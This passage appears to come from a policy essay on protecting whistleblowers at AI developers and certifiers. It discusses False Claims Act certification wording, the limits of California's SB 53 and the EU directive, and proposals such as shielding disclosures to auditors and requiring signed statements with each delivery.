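However, a whistleblower's case can depend on how the certification is worded. In April 2026 an appeal court threw out a False Claims Act case against the city of Detroit over its transport for disabled people. The whistleblowers said the city's performance reports used a 40-minute pickup window when the rules required 30 minutes. According to Gibson Dunn, the city had certified that it "agrees to comply" with federal requirements, and the court held that a promise about the future could not support a claim of false certification. An AI supplier that tells an agency "we will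 test each version" may be safer from such a suit than one that writes "we tested this version and it passed". Agencies that want honest certificates should ask for the second kind of statement with every delivery.

### When a certificate counts against the reporter

When a worker warns that a product is flawed, her manager can reply that independent experts certified it and found nothing wrong. This is a fair reply if the experts checked for the problem she raised. For example, if she thinks tumour-detection software misses small tumours, but the certifier tested it on hundreds of them, she may well be mistaken.

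A certificate is no evidence against a whistleblower who says that the company deceived the certifier, because the certificate would exist whether or not she was right. It is also no evidence against her if she reports a problem outside the standard, such as a hiring tool's treatment of older applicants when the certifier tested only for sex and race. Regulators who receive such a report should check what the certificate covers before giving it any weight.

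A certificate may help the company in court too. Under the False Claims Act, whether a company acted knowingly depends on what it actually believed, and a company with a certificate can say it believed its product complied. Written warnings make that claim harder to maintain. In a 2026 drug-pricing case that Gibson Dunn describes, an appeals court let a suit proceed partly because the agency had issued guidance that contradicted the company's reading of the rules. A dated memo in which an engineer explains which line of the certificate is false and why might serve a similar purpose.

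### Talking to auditors, and working for one

Workers often can't tell whether they may speak freely to an auditor. Their contracts forbid them to share confidential information with outsiders, but the company itself has invited the auditor in. After OpenAI's October dismissals, Nolan observed that the company was drawing a line between permitted and forbidden sharing just as the industry was starting to admit outside evaluators. SB 53 protects warnings about danger when they go to certain listed recipients, and auditors are not on the list. An engineer could lose her job for answering an auditor's question truthfully, and this part of the law would not cover her.

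The certifier's own employees have a different problem. An assessor may discover that a client has submitted a false sample, or that her own employer is passing products that should fail. Reporting either could lose her employer a client, and she probably owes that client confidentiality. SB 53's rule on warnings about danger applies to frontier developers, not the firms that assess them, so she would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law and show a legal violation. The EU directive gives her better protection because it covers breaches at another organisation that a worker deals with through her job, which includes an assessor's client.

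### Proposals for joining the two

The most direct proposal is a law that would protect any worker who gives relevant information to an auditor or certifier during an examination, and void contract terms that forbid it. The auditor would keep the worker's name from the company and pass evidence of serious deception to the regulator.

Charlie Bullock's doubts about protecting disclosures to private groups apply less strongly to disclosures to auditors. The company has already given the auditor access and can require it to keep information confidential, and the protection would cover only information relevant to the audit. A better objection is that the company usually pays the auditor. An auditor that wants next year's contract may reveal which worker spoke or play down what she said. Workers would therefore still need the right to go straight to a regulator, and paying auditors centrally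 would make the protection more credible.

Routine interviews could also hide who spoke up. Suppose 3 members of a 40-person safety team know that the company withheld a failed test. An auditor who interviews 12 of the 40 at random has about a 67% chance of meeting at least one of them. If the auditor interviews all 40 in private, managers can't work out from the schedule who talked. This takes more staff time, and managers may coach people beforehand, but the three don't have to ask for a meeting.

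A second proposal would have suppliers sign a statement with each delivery, confirming that the product sold is the version tested and that the company has disclosed every failed test the standard covers. Workers could then report a specific false statement. Suppliers could object that triple damages are too harsh for a clerical mistake, and small firms might stop bidding for government work. Limiting the statement to those two facts would ease these concerns, as does the Act's requirement of knowledge or recklessness. The agency must also be willing to stop paying when a statement proves false, because if it pays regardless, the statement will soon be useless under the *Escobar* test.

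Certifiers could also examine how a company treats its own whistleblowers. ISO/IEC 42001's controls already include a process for reporting concerns about AI systems. Besides reading the policy, a certifier could follow a sample of reports to see what the company did and whether the people who made them still work there. It shouldn't mark a company down for receiving many reports, since Stubben and Welch found that companies with busier hotlines tended to face fewer lawsuits. However, the company might then present the certificate as proof that its staff are free to speak, and a worker who says otherwise would have to dispute the certificate too.

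The eClinicalWorks settlement combined whistleblowing and certification after the fact. For five years, the company had to retain an independent organisation to assess its software quality controls and send written reports twice a year to the company and the health department's inspector general. The company still hired its own overseer, a weakness Gujarat's reforms tried to remove, but the findings went directly to an official who could act on them. The company also had to tell its customers promptly about safety problems.

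Certifiers' own staff need protection when they report concerns to the regulator or to the body that accredits their employer. Some clients would probably show certifiers less if any assessor could pass on what she sees, and certifiers may object for that reason. But a certifier can refuse to certify a client that withholds evidence, and protecting only reports to those two recipients would keep trade secrets out of the press.
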